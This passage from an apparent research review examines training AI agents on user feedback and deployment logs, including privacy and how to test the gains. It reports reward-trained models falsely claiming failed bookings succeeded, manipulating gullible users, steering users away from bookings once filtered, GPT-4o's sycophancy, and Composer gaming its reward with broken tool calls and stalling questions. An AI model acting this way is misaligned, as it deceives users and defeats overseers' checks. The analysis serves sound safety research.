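One aim of Act I was to get curated conversations that encourage cooperation between humans and AI into future training data. On Manifund, its organiser lists not achieving this as one way the project could fail. The page gives no evidence that such conversations have changed a model.

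Published transcripts could plausibly affect how later models behave, since models have already learned Pokémon walkthroughs and the stock example of an AI that makes paperclips from published text. But a model may learn a story about cooperation without becoming more cooperative. The organiser could test whether a later model was trained on the transcripts by publishing a random half of them and checking whether the model predicts that half better than the rest. To test whether the transcripts change the model's behaviour, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the transcripts and one without.

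Publishing failures could also have unwanted effects. A model trained on many accounts of agents despairing over misclicks might learn that agents behave this way. Models can also learn to recognise a test from published logs of it. Whoever publishes logs has to weigh these risks against the logs' value to researchers.

### When approval rises and success falls

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gave an early warning that rewarding a model for user approval can teach it to deceive. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had gone through.

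In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users' habits and to give everyone else sensible advice. The researchers designed the simulated users to rate this way, so these experiments show only that training can produce such behavior.

User approval and task success can diverge, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent handles 1,000 booking requests before training on user ratings and another 1,000 afterwards. Users approve of 60% of completed bookings, 10% of failures the agent admits and 50% of failures it reports as successes.

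| Outcome | Before training | After training | Approved immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking completed | 700 | 650 | 60% |
| Failed and admitted | 250 | 50 | 10% |
| Failed but reported as a success | 50 | 300 | 50% |
| **Thumbs-up** | **470** | **545** | |

The thumbs-up rate rises from 47% to 54.5%, while task success falls from 70% to 65%. Users approve of a false report nearly as often as a real booking, so training does little to reward the agent for trying a second airline when the first one fails. If users rated the agent after their travel date instead, nobody would approve of a booking that didn't exist. The thumbs-up rate would fall from 44.5% to 39.5%, and the developers would see that the new version is worse.

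#### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a real case of excessive approval-seeking. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

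OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and users in a small randomised trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

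The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used as a reward, and a model trained to win approval tends to score well on such ratings. OpenAI also conceded in its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and will block a release over its testers' concerns even when the trial results look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. But abandoning ratings entirely would also discard the thumbs-downs, which often identify real mistakes. It would be better to investigate the complaints and give much less weight to the praise.

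Neither OpenAI nor Meta reports the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced, but neither describes looking for it. Harm to 2% of users would barely change an average over all of them. Han and colleagues did break down their results by type of use, and found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so those conversations would be a sensible place to look for harm.

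### Untypical users, late results and private data

Few people give feedback, and those who do are unusual. Heart reactions at Meta cluster in personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, so a model trained on them learns mostly from these uses. Text feedback is also unevenly spread. In WildChat, users who are still writing after the fifth turn are mostly trying to get the AI to fix a reply.

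Developers can ask a random sample of users for a rating instead of waiting for volunteers, and give more weight to ratings from groups that rarely answer. They can also limit how much data any one person contributes. When Jin and colleagues built two training sets of equal size, the one from 1,268 users gave better results than the one from ten.

Late results are a harder problem, especially for long deployments. Suppose a decision on Monday raises an agent's chance of success on Friday from 50% to 60%. Researchers would need nearly 400 runs with the decision and nearly 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect from the final results. At the Village's estimated $8 per agent-hour, 800 40-hour runs would cost roughly $256,000, and they would test only one of the thousands of decisions an agent makes in a week.

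Jackson and colleagues usually get a user's reaction within an hour of an edit, and they leave learning from longer tasks to future work. They expect feedback on those tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. For long tasks, Wang and colleagues have a judge score each step as well as the result. This gives the model far more feedback to learn from, but the judge can only score a step on how good it looks at the time, so it might well have given o3's contact list a high score.

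Researchers could check the judge on a few important decisions by restarting several copies of the agent from the same saved memory, forcing a different choice in half of them, and comparing the results. They also need to keep an exact record of what the agent saw. *Work Agents* points out that these records help separate the model's errors from infrastructure faults. For example, a reward based only on the outcome would have punished Quinn, an agent in *Agents of Chaos*, for the provider errors that cut off its replies.

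Training on deployment data also puts private information at risk. In *OpenClaw-RL*, users' devices send their conversations and tool results to a training server. Access keys control who can connect to the server, but they don't prevent a model from memorising a customer's address and repeating it to someone else. If a user asks a company to delete a log, removing what a model has learned from it is much harder than deleting the log itself.

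Before training on deployment data, developers should ask users to opt in, and should remove identifying details from the records. They can test for memorisation by putting invented phone numbers in some of the records and checking whether the trained model can complete them. In a long deployment, much of the private material comes from strangers who wrote to the agent and never agreed to have their messages used for training. Leaving those messages out would be safest, but it would also remove some of the most useful feedback.

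### Reward hacking by a model in use

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to exploit its reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by making a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other case was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Questions are often a good idea, so no single conversation would have shown the fault. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling steeply and changed the reward.

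Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are less likely to succeed in real use, because people with work to do will object, and each objection serves as a bug report. This is a good argument for faults that users can see, but it fails for the simulated bookings, where the user couldn't see the error. It probably fails for calculator hacking too, since a user who gets a correct sum has no reason to complain.

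Developers who train models on live data therefore need to monitor behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. A coding company might track reply length and the rates of broken tool calls, questions and refusals, and stop releasing new versions when one of these changes sharply. With a five-hour cycle, a model can go through more than 30 versions in a week, so a weekly check would be too slow.

Developers can also change how they combine rewards. Han and colleagues added the Love reward to the others as a weighted sum, so a reply could make up for being less useful by being charming. They suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but they haven't tested this.

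### Removing the sign and keeping the cause

Training against whatever revealed a bad incident can teach a model a less obvious way to get the same result. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the agent stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. Both tactics avoided the low rating that came with admitting an error, and the filter had removed only the more obvious one.

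They also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the agent remained nearly as harmful to gullible users. But it looked safer on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so developers could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had solved the problem.

Reading the models' reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. The trained models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though their training included no written reasoning.

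Training models on the AI Village's deception review would carry a similar risk. If developers penalized agents for writing that they intended to make something up, the agents might stop writing down such intentions. Falsehoods without a stated intention, such as those in the emails to charities, might continue.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) gives a milder example, using agents that learn from simulated shop customers. The reward checks only whether the shop's database is correct at the end, so it can't show whether an agent waited for permission. Agents trained with ideal customers, whose messages always arrive in full, learn to go ahead even when the customer's confirmation has been lost.

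The best protection is to keep at least one way of detecting the problem out of the training. For the bookings, developers could train on users' ratings and the filter's outputs, but test the agent by checking with the airline whether a ticket exists. They should also remove the cause where they can. Here, they could show users the tool's error message before asking for a rating, so that a false report would no longer get a good one.

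### Testing whether the training helped

To show that training on deployment data has made a model more helpful, developers have to randomly assign users or tasks to the old or new version of the model and compare the two versions on outcomes that they didn't use as a reward. They should then repeat the comparison in a new long-running deployment, because the model may have learned habits that work only with the people and websites in its training data.

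Stoianov and colleagues come closest to the first half of this. They rewarded answers for being supported by the agent's sources and for covering the operator's verified claims. Their live tests measured other things, including how often a conversation closed without a human operator and how much time operators spent on each customer. The first test lasted nine days and involved 19,118 customers.

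| Version | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scripted bot | 63.3% | baseline | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | not reported |
| Trained on examples | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with a style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The style reward favoured answers that resembled templates based on operators' replies. The version trained with this reward did clearly worse with real customers than the final version, even though a judge in offline comparisons preferred its answers in 74.2% of cases that weren't ties.

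A conversation can close because the customer has given up, so the team also measured the share of people who came back within 48 hours. In a second test with about 17,500 conversations per group, 28.9% came back after using the final version, compared with 34.1% after using the old bot. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the reviewed conversations with the new agent and 25.9% of those with the old bot.

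This is good evidence that the new agent served customers better than the bot did. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on deployment data, because neither test included the original Qwen3.6-27B for comparison. GPT-5.5 did about as well without that training. The main benefit may have been that the company could match a large model from an outside supplier with a smaller one it could run itself.

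Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for agents that run for a week or more. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a 160-day randomised test in two Chinese provinces, but the system tested only ranked potential customers for human sales staff. It learned from sales results, and sales rose by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a randomised live test of a search assistant on the platform RedNote, but the assistant's users typically ask a question, read the answer and leave.

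This gap also exists outside language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. Companies that do use reinforcement learning in production mostly limit it to a narrow part of a larger system, where decisions are frequent and results arrive quickly, but neither is true for an agent with a week-long goal.

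Keeping written notes is a simpler alternative to training. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a long research campaign in which the agent accumulated notes without any change to its weights. It argues that a training method should have to preserve more of what the agent learned than those notes do. The notes are also easier to read, correct and delete than changes to the weights.

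A suitable experiment would compare three groups of agents built from the same starting model. The first group's model would train on logs from an earlier deployment. The second group's model would get the same amount of training on ordinary agent tasks, to show whether the logs matter or whether any extra training would help. The third group's model would get no extra training, but its prompt would contain a short list of lessons from the logs. All the agents would start with empty memories in a setting that none of the logs came from, and each group would need many separate runs.

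For agents like those in the Village, the researchers could count the factual claims in outgoing messages that the records support, the real people who benefit from the work and the people who complain. They would choose these measures before training and keep them out of the reward. If the first group did no better than the third, developers would have little reason to accept the risks of training on people's data.
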